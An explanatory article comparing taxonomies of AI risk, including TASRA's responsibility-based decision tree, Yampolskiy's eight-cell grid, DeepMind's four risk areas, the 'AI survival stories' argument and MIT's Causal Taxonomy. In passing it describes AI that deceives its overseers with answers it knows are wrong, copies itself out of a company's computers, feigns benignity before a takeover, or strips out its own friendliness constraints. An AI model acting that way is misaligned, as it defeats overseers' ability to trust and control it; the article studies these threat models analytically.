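# Taxonomies of AI risk: those designed to be complete and those compiled from existing lists

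## What a taxonomy of AI risk is, and what "complete" can mean

A taxonomy of AI risk is a set of categories for the ways artificial intelligence can lead to harm, together with rules for placing cases in those categories. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gathered 74 documents that classify AI risks, all but five of them from after 2020. It counted 1,725 risks across these documents.

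Most AI risk taxonomies exist so that people can check a product, a company's safety plan, a draft law or a research agenda against them. Such a check can miss risks that the taxonomy omits, so the people who write taxonomies like to be able to call them complete. "Complete" can mean at least three different things, and a taxonomy can meet the easiest standard while falling far short of the others.

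### Hazard, harm, risk and failure mode

The vocabulary comes from safety engineering. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Kaplan and Garrick's *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981) uses the ocean to explain how a hazard differs from a risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone crossing it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small aboard the *Queen Elizabeth*.

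Risk is harder to define. The Society for Risk Analysis (2018) judged it unrealistic to expect agreement on one set of definitions, and its glossary lists seven for "risk". The first and loosest is "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence". The MIT team applied this definition to AI, defining an AI risk as any such possibility "associated with the development or deployment of artificial intelligence".

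This definition is broad enough to include unfair treatment, loss of privacy and the concentration of economic power, none of which fits easily under ISO/IEC's definition of harm. It also leaves out how likely the occurrence is and how bad it would be, whereas ISO/IEC defines risk as the combination of the two. Kaplan and Garrick ask three questions about risk: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? They answer with a table in which each row is a triplet (s, p, x), a scenario with its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of rows. A taxonomy of AI risk usually supplies only the first column. Slattery and colleagues say that theirs, which includes both plagiarism and biological weapons, records neither likelihood nor severity.

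A failure mode is more specific than a risk. Electropedia, an online vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines it as the manner in which failure occurs, and gives the example of a valve that does not open. The US Department of Energy's glossary entry *Failure Mode* gives the example of a pump that will not run because of a seized shaft or a faulty circuit breaker. In the first example the failure mode is what an observer sees, but in the second it is the cause of what an observer sees, so the number of failure modes someone counts depends on which meaning they use.

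In AI, a failure mode is a specific way in which an AI system, or the people and institutions using it, can cause harm. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule to separate failure modes so that AI judges can sort the mistakes of coding assistants. Two incidents show the same failure mode if one concrete safeguard would detect or prevent both, and different ones if a safeguard against one would miss the other. The safeguard must be more concrete than "be more careful".

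### Exhaustive, mutually exclusive, and within what scope

If a lost-property office has shelves for umbrellas, bags and phones, its categories are mutually exclusive, because no object belongs on two shelves. They are not exhaustive, because a glove belongs on none. If the shelves were instead labelled "bags", "black things" and "neither", every object would have a shelf but a black bag would have two, so the categories would be exhaustive but not mutually exclusive. The labels "has a strap" and "has no strap" would be both, but they wouldn't help a passenger looking for a phone.

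*A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems* (Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann, 2013) includes both properties in its definition of a taxonomy. It defines a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with at least two characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic on each dimension. Many published AI risk lists would not meet this definition. For example, AI-generated disinformation fits two of the MIT team's seven domains of harm. Such lists do count as taxonomies in the looser sense of categories plus rules for placing cases.

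Neither property means anything until someone has stated the taxonomy's scope, the set of things it has to sort. With AI, the scope isn't obvious. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that some definitions of an "AI incident" include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. A list that is exhaustive under the narrower definition may have gaps under the wider one.

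Whether a case counts against a taxonomy depends on the taxonomy's scope. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) classifies breakdowns between people and AI agents, meaning systems that take actions towards a user's goals. The team took 950 candidate records from two public collections of incidents and discarded 255 because they involved no real agent, no actual failure, or a failure that arose outside the interaction, such as a dispute over training data. Because those 255 records are out of scope, they don't count against the team's twelve categories, but they would if someone used the categories as a list of everything that goes wrong with agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) deals with this problem by marking each record outside its taxonomy's scope, so readers can tell those records from the cases its categories ought to cover.

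Many taxonomies divide categories into subcategories, and a leaf is a category that is not divided further. If the office divides its bags into suitcases and handbags and stops there, "suitcases" is a leaf. A residual category holds everything that the named categories leave out. The clerk can make the system exhaustive by adding a shelf marked "other", but that label gives no information about the items on the shelf, such as gloves.

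Kaplan and Garrick did the same thing in earnest. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of accidents at nuclear power plants, had objected that it had to be incomplete because any list of accidents is finite and the number of possible accidents is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick added a row called "other" to the table and declared the list logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick, but argued that it is better than worrying in general about what nobody has thought of, because the analyst has to give the last row a probability and support it with evidence.

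That defence works only if somebody puts a number on the "other" row. Without one, the row just gives unexpected cases a place to go. Even with a number, it can hide things its authors already know about. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorts 150 failures in products assembled from several AI components into five categories. Its summary table lists the three most common failure modes in each category and groups the rest in rows such as "other retrieval modes". Those five rows hold about one in six of the failures.

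### Three claims in one word

Someone who calls a taxonomy complete may be claiming any of these:

1. Every case within the scope falls into some category.
2. Every important difference between cases has a category of its own.
3. Someone has named every failure mode inside each category.

"Exhaustive" means only the first, which can be true while the other two are false, as a small example shows.

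Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about medicines. An analyst sorts the ways it could hurt customers into two groups, harm that somebody intended and harm that nobody intended. These are the only two possibilities, so every case has a place, including accidents that have not happened yet.

The leaf marked "unintended" groups together cases that anyone responsible for fixing the service needs to tell apart. One customer takes far too much of a drug because the chatbot mixed up milligrams and micrograms. Another gets correct answers every time and stops talking to the pharmacist, so nobody notices that two of her prescriptions interact. Checking each dose against a reference table would have prevented the first harm but not the second, which came from a change in how the shop runs.

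The analyst can fix that by splitting the leaf into "wrong answer" and "right answer, harmful result". But "wrong answer" is still only a heading, which covers every such error without identifying any of them. The errors include mixing up units, recommending an adult dose for a child, ignoring an allergy that the customer mentioned early in a long conversation, and presumably others that no one at the pharmacy has thought of.

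*TASRA*, Critch and Russell's (2023) taxonomy of society-wide risks from AI, gives a more extreme example. It suggests that sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number would produce an exhaustive taxonomy with two categories and no analytical value.

The second and third claims are also vaguer than they look. Which differences are "important" depends on what the taxonomy is for. Nickerson and colleagues give the example of computers, which a buyer interested in processing power would want sorted differently from a buyer interested in ease of use. Naming every failure mode has no definite end without a rule for when two failures are the same. Kaplan and Garrick observed that their own "scenarios" were really categories. "Pipe break", for example, stands for breaks of many kinds and sizes, each doing slightly different damage, and one could subdivide them forever. Li and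 colleagues' safeguard rule gives a place to stop, but it makes the number of failure modes depend on which safeguards people know how to build.

Nickerson and colleagues, who write about how to develop taxonomies, say a useful one should be "comprehensive", which can mean either that it classifies all known objects in its domain or that it includes every dimension of them that matters. They also want it to be "robust", with enough distinctions to tell the objects apart, and warn that this makes it harder to keep the taxonomy short. None of their criteria requires a full list of what lies inside each category, and the first meaning of "comprehensive" covers only known objects. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies these criteria to people who might misuse freely downloadable AI models. It calls its taxonomy comprehensive because it classifies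 the full range of actors that developers' safety policies currently describe, along with concerns from the literature on weapons and hacking. This is good evidence that the taxonomy has a place for actors already described in print, but weak evidence that it has a place for any others.

### Derived taxonomies and compiled inventories

A derived taxonomy starts from the scope and splits it by questions whose answers cover every possibility. It is modeled on the fault tree, a diagram in which safety engineers put the failure they want to avoid at the root and test one condition at each branch, typically whether some part is working. If the answers at every branch cover all the possibilities, the leaves must cover every case. Critch and Russell follow this principle with questions about whose actions led to a harm and whether those actions were deliberate. Building such a tree requires no accident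 reports, and the finished tree has room for events that have never happened before. However, a leaf can be logically necessary and still be no more informative than "unintended" in the pharmacy example.

A compiled inventory is made by collecting documents, incidents or generated scenarios and then grouping them. Wang and colleagues began with 200 incidents, wrote a short description of what had broken down in each, and gathered similar descriptions into candidate categories. They merged two categories when both described the same breakdown, and split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. The MIT AI Risk Repository, the largest inventory of this kind, is compiled from published lists. Every category in a compiled inventory contains something, because the compiler created it to group material already collected. But a new case may not fit any of the categories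 unless one of them is "other".

Taxonomies are often built by more than one method. Wang and colleagues drew their twelve categories from the incidents, but took the three stages of interaction that group them from older design guidelines. Readers often cannot tell how a taxonomy was made. Nickerson and colleagues examined 73 papers that proposed taxonomies in information systems, computer science and business. They judged that 27 worked upwards from cases, 19 worked downwards from theory, and 24 relied on the authors' intuition. Thirty of the 73 did not identify their method.

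### Who relies on these lists

Developers use taxonomies before release to find things to fix. In ISO/IEC's procedure, a team identifies each hazard, estimates its risk, and reduces that risk if it is too high. A hazard the team misses therefore gets no estimate and no safeguard. The product may still count as safe, because the ISO/IEC guide defines "safe" as protected from *recognized* hazards that are likely to cause harm, not from all hazards.

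Leaving out a risk on purpose is different, provided readers can see the reason. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks one developer down for omitting persuasion and loss of control from its safety framework without justification. The framework did set out four tests that a risk had to pass, including that the outcome be catastrophic and that existing tools could not already produce it. The reviewers accepted that these tests implied a reason for the exclusions, but they wanted the company to say which test each excluded risk failed. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell whether a risk was left out deliberately or by oversight.

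An incomplete taxonomy can lead an auditor to give false assurance. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* describes an AI audit as an evaluation of whether a system meets the requirements of a normative framework. If the framework omits a risk, a system with that problem can pass even if the auditor makes no mistakes.

Regulators use lists of risks to specify what words like "harm" mean in a statute, and no one has a duty to address a risk that the list omits. *AI Risk Management*, a draft European standard, is meant to help providers of AI systems identify and control risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider could fully comply with it without considering whether its product concentrates economic power, a risk that the MIT list includes.

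Researchers read taxonomies to find gaps to work on. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compared its 15 categories of risk from workplace AI agents with ten established classifications, and found that two of its categories, operational failures and strategic failures, had no full match in any of the ten. A comparison like this can reveal missing categories, but a problem that already fits under a broad heading is easier to miss. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that AI safety work has overlooked deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop exercising. In the MIT list, deskilling fits under "loss of human agency and autonomy", a subdomain whose description mentions people becoming "cognitively enfeebled". But none of the list's 24 subdomains is named after deskilling, and a researcher who scans the headings for neglected problems could easily conclude that someone is already working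 on it.

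## Deriving categories from questions about responsibility and intent

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *TASRA* because few earlier works on society-wide or extinction-level risks from AI had attempted an exhaustive taxonomy. When Critch announced *TASRA* online in June 2023, he expected specialists to find many of its ideas familiar, but hoped it would persuade a wider public of the value of using "logically exhaustive arguments to identify risks".

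The taxonomy covers harm on the scale of a whole society. Harm to individuals counts once it is widespread enough, so the taxonomy includes a chatbot that makes millions of people anxious but not a single fatal crash of a self-driving car.

### Five questions and six types

A fault tree can test any condition at a branch, so Critch and Russell could build theirs from questions about people. Every case reaches a leaf if the answers at each branch cover all the possibilities, and it reaches only one leaf if no two answers at the same branch can both be true. A yes/no question with a definite answer meets both conditions.

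Critch and Russell's decision tree starts from the premise that AI technology has caused harm at a societal scale. Five yes/no questions follow, where a "yes" leads to the next question and a "no" ends the search.

| Question | Type if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is a unified group, such as a company or an army, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
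| Did the creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Willful indifference |
| Are the creators primarily state actors? | 5. Criminal weaponization (if yes, 6. State weaponization) |

"Bigger than expected" includes laboratory leaks and free software that proves surprisingly addictive. "Worse than expected" covers ambitious products that go wrong. In one of the paper's stories, an email assistant learns from the suggestions people accept, and people accept more when the assistant makes them nervous about offending others. Over several years, a large part of the population becomes anxious and easily offended. "Willful indifference" covers harm that creators foresee and tolerate as a side effect of seeking profit or influence.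 The two weaponization types cover deliberate harm, such as terrorism and war.

Critch and Russell's real example of diffusion of responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. People stepped in and reversed the damage.

Their fictional example, the "production web", ends worse. Competing firms sell software that advises managers, and the managers find that it can do most of their jobs. Companies that automate fully can negotiate and deliver faster than those that keep human staff, so they prefer to deal with one another. The other companies either automate fully or fail. Eventually a group of automated companies in materials, construction, utilities, freight and manufacturing can run without input from outside the group.

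At first this benefits nearly everyone, because goods become very cheap. But each company pursues a mixture of profit, size, market share and status that its software copied from human business leaders. Once the companies no longer need people, those goals give them no reason to protect people, and they use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen. By then humanity depends on them for basic needs and struggles to agree on when and how to shut them down. No single company is the culprit, because a great many firms each automated in response to competitors doing the same.

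The order of the questions affects where cases end up. Five yes/no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers. The tree stops at the first "no", so sixteen of them go to diffusion of responsibility and another eight go to "bigger than expected". Suppose a fraudster writes a scam program, expects to fool a few hundred people, and watches it spread to millions. He is a criminal who intended harm, but he did not expect a major impact on society, so the case goes under "bigger than expected", next to the laboratory leaks, rather than under "criminal weaponization".

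"Willful indifference" has the opposite problem, because the category covers more than its name suggests. A developer may expect a substantial risk, warn the public, spend heavily on precautions and cause a disaster anyway. It still counts as willfully indifferent under the tree's criteria, because it foresaw the risk and intended no harm. Such developers are plausible, since *TASRA* itself opens with a 2023 statement in which AI executives, among others, called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

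### Two cautions from the authors

Critch and Russell use their example of prime-numbered days to warn that an exhaustive taxonomy is not necessarily useful. They consider a taxonomy useful only to the extent that it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They chose accountability because it affects where to look for new risks and which policies might work.

They define five of their six types by what a technology's creators expected or intended. They describe Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, as a hedge in case those five are not exhaustive.

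The tree needs a hedge, even though it is meant to be exhaustive by construction, because the other five types are exhaustive only for technology with a unified creator. Type 1 covers everything else. It is a residual category, but it is far more informative than "other" because it comes with a real example, a mechanism and a proposed remedy.

The "diffusion of responsibility" category is defined by what its members lack, so it can include cases that its name does not describe. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) considers an AI that researchers extract from a radio signal from space. No company, army or social movement on Earth created this AI. There is hardly any responsibility to spread among different groups, but the AI would still go in this category unless the aliens count as a unified group.

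The hedge gives every case a place in the tree, but it also groups cases that call for different responses. Thousands of unconnected fraudsters might flood a payment system with false claims, or thousands of honest shops might set off a shortage with their pricing software. Neither harm has a unified creator, so both fall into the same type before the question of intent comes up. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids this by treating intent and the number of agents behind a harm as separate dimensions.

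It also doesn't catch everything that could go wrong with the other five types. Suppose one company clearly built a system, but its engineers expected a disaster and its executives did not. The company is a unified creator, so the case gets past the first question, but there is then no correct answer to whether "the creators" expected a substantial risk. An analyst could decide that a company divided in this way is not a unified group, but then nobody could answer the first question without looking ahead to the third.

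### One case, several leaves

In an invented example of this sort of trouble, a software firm sells supermarkets an assistant that orders stock. The firm built it on a language model that a university had released for free, and each supermarket chain sets its own targets for it. Within two years, most large chains in the region use it. After news of a slightly poor rice harvest, every copy of the assistant orders rice early, the price jumps, and every copy responds by ordering more. Shops in four countries have no rice for weeks.

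1. Is a unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? Yes, the firm, but this is open to dispute. The firm made the ordering assistant. Nobody in particular made the collection of interacting copies, with the university's model inside them and the chains' targets on top, and it was the interaction that emptied the shelves. On that view the case belongs under diffusion of responsibility. The tree's wording does not settle the matter, because the question is about who created the technology while the description of Type 1 also mentions its use.
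2. Did the creators expect a major impact on society? Yes, but this is open to dispute. The firm's brochure promised to change how a continent eats. Its engineers thought they were writing stock-control software, and if their view counts, the harm was bigger than expected.
3. Did they expect a substantial risk? Yes, but this is open to dispute. An analyst at the firm wrote a memo warning that many copies might all order at once, and her manager read it and did nothing. If one memo is not enough to make this the firm's expectation, the harm was worse than expected.
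4. Did they intend to harm anyone? No, which makes the case one of willful indifference. Even this is open to dispute, though less so. The firm had advertised that its customers would get scarce goods before their rivals, and a rival's loss is a harm to someone.
5. Are the creators primarily state actors? No, and nobody would dispute it. The question arises only if the answer to the previous one is yes, in which case a lawful sales pitch counts as "criminal weaponization".

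Four of the five answers are open to dispute, and the case could fall into any of five types. The fault-tree principle still holds, because the case falls into one of the types whichever answers are accepted.

The choice of leaf still matters because Critch and Russell suggest different remedies for different types. For diffusion of responsibility, they want institutions that monitor how companies' systems interact, and for harm that is larger than expected, software that takes account of how many copies of it are running. For willful indifference, they want audits, and AI systems that auditors can understand. All three remedies would have helped with the rice shortage, but a team that settled on a single leaf might recommend only one.

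The tree would need more rules for two analysts to reach the same leaf, for example on whose expectation counts as the company's and whether many copies of a program are one technology or many.

### Assumptions hidden in a question

Critch and Russell say that Yampolskiy's taxonomy is not exhaustive, because it presumes that the creators of an AI system share one intention. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorts systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by whether the cause was someone's intent, someone's mistake, the system's surroundings or the system's own changes to itself. The taxonomy has a gap because Yampolskiy asks how a particular system became dangerous, and the flash crash did not require any particular system to become dangerous. For a single system, it is hard to think of another kind of cause, especially as "surroundings"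 covers miscellaneous cases.

Yampolskiy remarks that groups of AIs may be dangerous even if every member is safe. But he has no category for this, so the remark appears in a passage about self-improving superhuman systems. Someone who used only the paper's table of categories as a checklist would not learn of the risk.

The same thing can happen with any question about "the creator". If the question is whether the creator intended harm, the answer is "no" both when a creator meant no harm and when there is no single creator. Labeling the "no" branch "mistake" covers only the first case, but the split still looks exhaustive. One way to catch this is to write down what must exist for either label to make sense, then look for a harm that could happen without it.

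That test applies to *TASRA*'s own tree, whose questions are all about creators rather than users. *TASRA* lists the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under "bigger than expected", but its discussion of criminal weaponization includes delivery drones repurposed to carry explosives. These placements are consistent only if a criminal who modifies a system becomes its creator.

A more influential split divides AI risks into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, reported that it had become the prevailing approach. Misuse meant that people use AI unethically, most clearly when they do so with malice, and accidents meant that AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Although these categories sound like "on purpose" and "not on purpose", they leave some risks out, because misuse is about what a person does and an accident is about what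 a system does. A technology can do harm while everyone uses it properly and it works as designed.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railways in 1914. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a world war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but on this account they contributed to the war without being misused or malfunctioning. The AI example involves nuclear deterrence, which depends on each country being able to strike back after an attack. If AI makes hidden missiles and submarines easier to find, a government that fears losing them has a reason to strike first, and the resulting war might not involve any AI system.

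They called this way of looking at risk "structural" and said it is needed when the risk would stay about the same even if any one agent behaved differently. Accident and misuse, by contrast, both direct attention to a single agent, such as a malicious user or a careless engineer, whose better behaviour would have made the harm much less likely.

However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside the other two, and one of their examples shows why it makes an awkward third category. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, when Uber's new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting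 the project. The crash was an accident, but it also had structural causes. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that a category of risks with especially important structural causes would have vague boundaries.

The labels also imply judgements about blame. In an online discussion titled *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x risk dichotomy* ("x risk" is short for existential risk), one participant placed disasters caused by negligence between accident and misuse, because nobody intends them but somebody is at fault. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, replied that "accident" can imply blame, since people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and hold Boeing responsible. He thought "structural" was the label that suggested no person or organization had done wrong. If both are right about how people hear these words, a company would benefit from having its failures classified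 as "structural".

### Grouping by remedy

Structural risk did become a category, in Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds nearly all skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, whose many authors include Dafoe, divide the risks into four areas:

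- Misuse: a user instructs the AI to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker has it help attack critical infrastructure.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving its overseers convincing answers that it knows to be wrong.
- Mistakes: the AI produces a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
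- Structural risks: harm arises among many people, organizations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues say these areas are not a taxonomy, because they are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". They grouped risks by the kind of defence each needs. Stopping a hostile person calls for different measures from stopping a hostile AI, so misuse and misalignment are separate areas. A misaligned AI that persuades a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company's computers belongs to both. They expect defences from both areas to be mostly adequate for such cases.

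They give an example of overlap between categories but not of a gap, although their definitions leave at least one. Suppose a government builds an AI system to destroy another country's power grid, and it works. The user is carrying out the developer's intent, so this is neither misuse nor misalignment. The system knew what it was doing, so it is not a mistake. If the government could have decided otherwise, it is not structural either. *TASRA* clearly covers this case as state weaponization, but it has no type for an AI that knowingly works against its developer. Such a case would be bigger than expected, worse than expected or willful indifference, depending on what the developer had foreseen.

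The boundary between misalignment and mistakes depends on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. They count an AI as acting knowingly even when it acts on a bias that training has made instinctive, or when it honestly believes a harmful action is good. Many people would call some of those cases mistakes.

For a company choosing which defences to build, overlap between areas does little harm, because a risk that belongs to two areas gets both sets of defences. A gap is worse, because a risk that belongs to no area may get no defences. Shah and colleagues also deliberately leave two of their four areas out of their plan. They omit mistakes because they expect ordinary testing and staged release to keep severe ones rare. They omit structural risks because each tends to need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that a developer can't create alone.

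### Categories from the ways an argument can fail

A taxonomy can also derive its categories from an argument. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) starts from an argument with two premises. The first is that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and the second is that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity therefore survives only if at least one premise is false, which means that either AI never becomes extremely powerful, or it does and humanity survives anyway.

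The technique works on any valid argument for a bad outcome, and an argument with more premises produces more categories. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the philosopher Leonard Dung has a longer argument, and that negating each of its premises would also produce a list of survival stories.

They then divide each possibility in two. AI might never become extremely powerful because the science is too hard ("technical plateau") or because humanity bans the research ("cultural plateau"). Extremely powerful AI might leave humanity alive because its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity ("alignment") or because people can reliably detect and disable any system with the goal of destroying them ("oversight").

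The division by premises is logically complete, but the four stories may not cover every case. For instance, research might stall because money runs out or the profession's norms discourage it, and neither is obviously a scientific barrier or a ban. Cappelen and colleagues leave readers to decide where such cases go. They also describe futures that fit badly under alignment or oversight, such as those in which God or aliens intervene, AI systems fail in every attempt to destroy humanity, people upload their minds and merge with the machines, or hostile AI systems hold one another in check. They treat most of these as special cases of alignment or oversight. This preserves the list of four, but "oversight" then has to include both an engineer switching a system off and divine intervention.

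The omissions matter more here than in most taxonomies, because Cappelen and colleagues use the four stories to calculate a probability. Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight save humanity, each on the supposition that the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so

P(destruction) = (1 − *t*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

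If each of the four survival stories has a 50% chance of saving humanity, the probability of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the danger is significant, at least 5% or so. They acknowledge that the formula assumes there are no other ways to survive, and suggest that readers who doubt this could add a term for "other survival stories". If a fifth story had a one-in-five chance of saving humanity after the other four failed, the 6.25% would fall to 5%.

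Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, centres his reply on this point. His main example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of which might keep the others from destroying humanity. That world has had no plateau, and it does not quite fit Cappelen and colleagues' definition of oversight, because AI systems rather than people do the restraining. Dung argues that because the list may omit other survival stories too, the method gives only an upper bound on the probability of destruction. He thinks the usual method, which multiplies the probabilities of the steps leading to disaster, gives a lower bound, and he recommends using both. Omitting a way to survive therefore makes the estimated danger too large, whereas omitting a way to be harmed makes it too small.

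Cappelen and colleagues accepted the world of many AI systems as a fifth story and agreed that their figure is an upper bound, but they doubt that it is far too high. Their analogy is a host who estimates whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons the friend might stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list could miss something, but it probably won't miss much. That is plausible for parties because hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up and know why. Nobody has comparable experience of surviving superhuman AI, and the first round of replies already added a story to the list.

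Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, questions the scope and the first premise. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. Vredenburgh would also count a future in which people live on with extremely low wellbeing. She also doubts that a technical plateau would make humanity safe. AI of modest ability could spread through finance, government and the military and gradually weaken them, as banks weakened before the financial crisis, until a shock caused them to fail together.

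Cappelen and colleagues conceded that their scope excludes lives of very low wellbeing. Their reply about technical plateau was that if fairly weak AI leads to extinction over hundreds of years, it was powerful enough to cause it, so no technical plateau had occurred. This fits their original definition of "extremely powerful" as having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival, and it keeps the division by premises exhaustive. It also means nobody could tell whether a technical plateau had been reached just by observing that AI had stopped improving.

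## Crossing several dimensions to make a grid of cases

Classification in a decision tree ends when a case reaches a leaf, so *TASRA*'s tree never records that the fraudster whose scam spread to millions meant harm. A grid instead applies every question to every case. The designer chooses several dimensions, lists the possible values of each, and makes a cell for every combination. In a grid made from *TASRA*'s five questions, the fraudster would fall in a cell that records both his intent and his surprise. Some of the other cells would make no sense, because a technology without a unified creator has nobody whose expectations could count.

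Each case has exactly one place in the grid, as it would in a tree, if the values on every dimension are exhaustive and mutually exclusive. A grid also has cells for combinations that nobody has reported, so a reader can ask why those cells are empty.

### Yampolskiy's eight cells

Yampolskiy crossed two stages at which an AI system can become dangerous with four causes, and gave examples for all eight combinations.

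| Cause | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | Someone with access, perhaps even a janitor, sabotages the software | A hacker reverses a plus or minus sign, and a system meant to cure cancer tries to cause it |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system mishears a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers upload the mind of an animal | A cosmic ray flips the one bit that keeps the system friendly |
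| Independently | A "seed" AI improves itself and starts to pursue its own goals | A superhuman AI strips out its built-in friendliness as a bias |

The cosmic ray example shows one benefit of grids. People asked to name the dangers of AI would rarely think of it, but someone filling in a grid needs an entry for "environment, after deployment". Yampolskiy concedes that the event is very unlikely but thinks designers should deal with it anyway.

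He acknowledges that a system can acquire dangerous properties at both stages and that most of the problems he describes fit several cells, so he put each problem where he thought it most likely to occur. He calls the line between before and after deployment "very blurry" for self-improving AI, and suggests dividing those cases by whether the system has reached human-level intelligence yet.

Software bugs cause a difficulty he doesn't mention. He lists bugs in the source code as a mistake before deployment and undetected bugs as a mistake after it. The same bug could belong in both categories, because "when" can refer to the day a programmer introduced it or the day it did damage.

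### From eight cells to twenty-seven

Slattery and colleagues wanted to sort the risks in the MIT repository by how they come about. They started from Yampolskiy's grid because it was simple and clearly defined, and because his paper was among the most cited they had found. Before using the grid, they split his "cause" into two dimensions, one for whether the danger came from inside or outside the system and one for whether anyone intended it.

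That split showed that an AI that does harm on purpose had no column of its own. Yampolskiy had thought of such an AI, one that pretends to be benign for years before taking over, but he had filed it under "independently" with everything else that originates in the system itself. The team translated "independently" as internal and unintentional, which left no place for it.

The team then revised the dimensions in three rounds.

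1. Three authors coded a set of risks, meaning that they assigned each risk a value on every dimension. They found "cause" too broad, because intent and timing both seemed to be part of it, and replaced it with "actor". They had been using "environmental", then a value of intent, only for risks that had no actor, so they moved it to the new dimension.
2. Two authors coded more risks and cut each dimension to two main values plus "other". "Environmental" disappeared as a separate value.
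3. Four experts and potential users reviewed the result. One objected that "actor" confuses agents with tools, since a gun is not an actor, and the team changed the word to "entity". It also rewrote its definitions of intention, which had been partly circular.

The team called the outcome the Causal Taxonomy. With three values on each of three dimensions, it has 27 cells.

| Dimension | Share of coded risks |
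|---|---|
| Entity: whose decision or action causes the risk | Human 38%, AI 42%, other 20% |
| Intent: whether the outcome was expected | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other 30% |
| Timing: when the risk occurs | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

"Intentional" here means the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. A company that knows its app will make teenagers anxious and releases it for the revenue would therefore seem to be acting intentionally, whereas *TASRA* would call it willfully indifferent. Figures from the two taxonomies are therefore not directly comparable.

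The team coded 1,480 of the 1,725 entries, or 86%. It judged that 136 of the rest gave too little information and that 87 were not risks under its definition, and it dropped the last 22 for other reasons, such as being too broad. On all three dimensions, "other" includes risks whose cause, intent or timing the original document left unclear, but the team did not put the 136 there. The coders evidently distinguished between vague entries and entries too vague to use, so the grid's formal completeness still depended on someone deciding which entries to include.

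In their article, Slattery and colleagues code 21% of risks as "other" on the entity dimension, meaning that the attribution was ambiguous or lay in the interaction between people and AI. Their supplement gives 20%. The category combines risks that arise from interaction with risks whose source the original authors didn't specify. The team doesn't say how many there are of each, so the figure can't be read as an estimate of how many AI risks arise from interaction.

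About half of the coded risks are "other" on at least one of the three dimensions, meaning that at least one of the three questions has no definite answer. That is a larger share than on any single dimension. The remaining half, found by adding up the team's figures, falls in the eight of the 27 cells that don't include "other". The largest cell, with 18% of the risks, is intentional harm by humans after deployment, and the next, with 14%, is unintentional harm by AI after deployment. Another 8% of the risks are "other" on all three dimensions.

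All these percentages describe how people write about risks, because the coders went by each document's wording and tried not to infer more. They assigned 71% of the entries on unfair discrimination to AI and 13% to humans, although people choose the data from which a biased system learns. If two documents described the same hiring tool, one using the phrase "biased algorithms" and the other "careless choice of training data", the coders would probably assign the first to AI and the second to humans.

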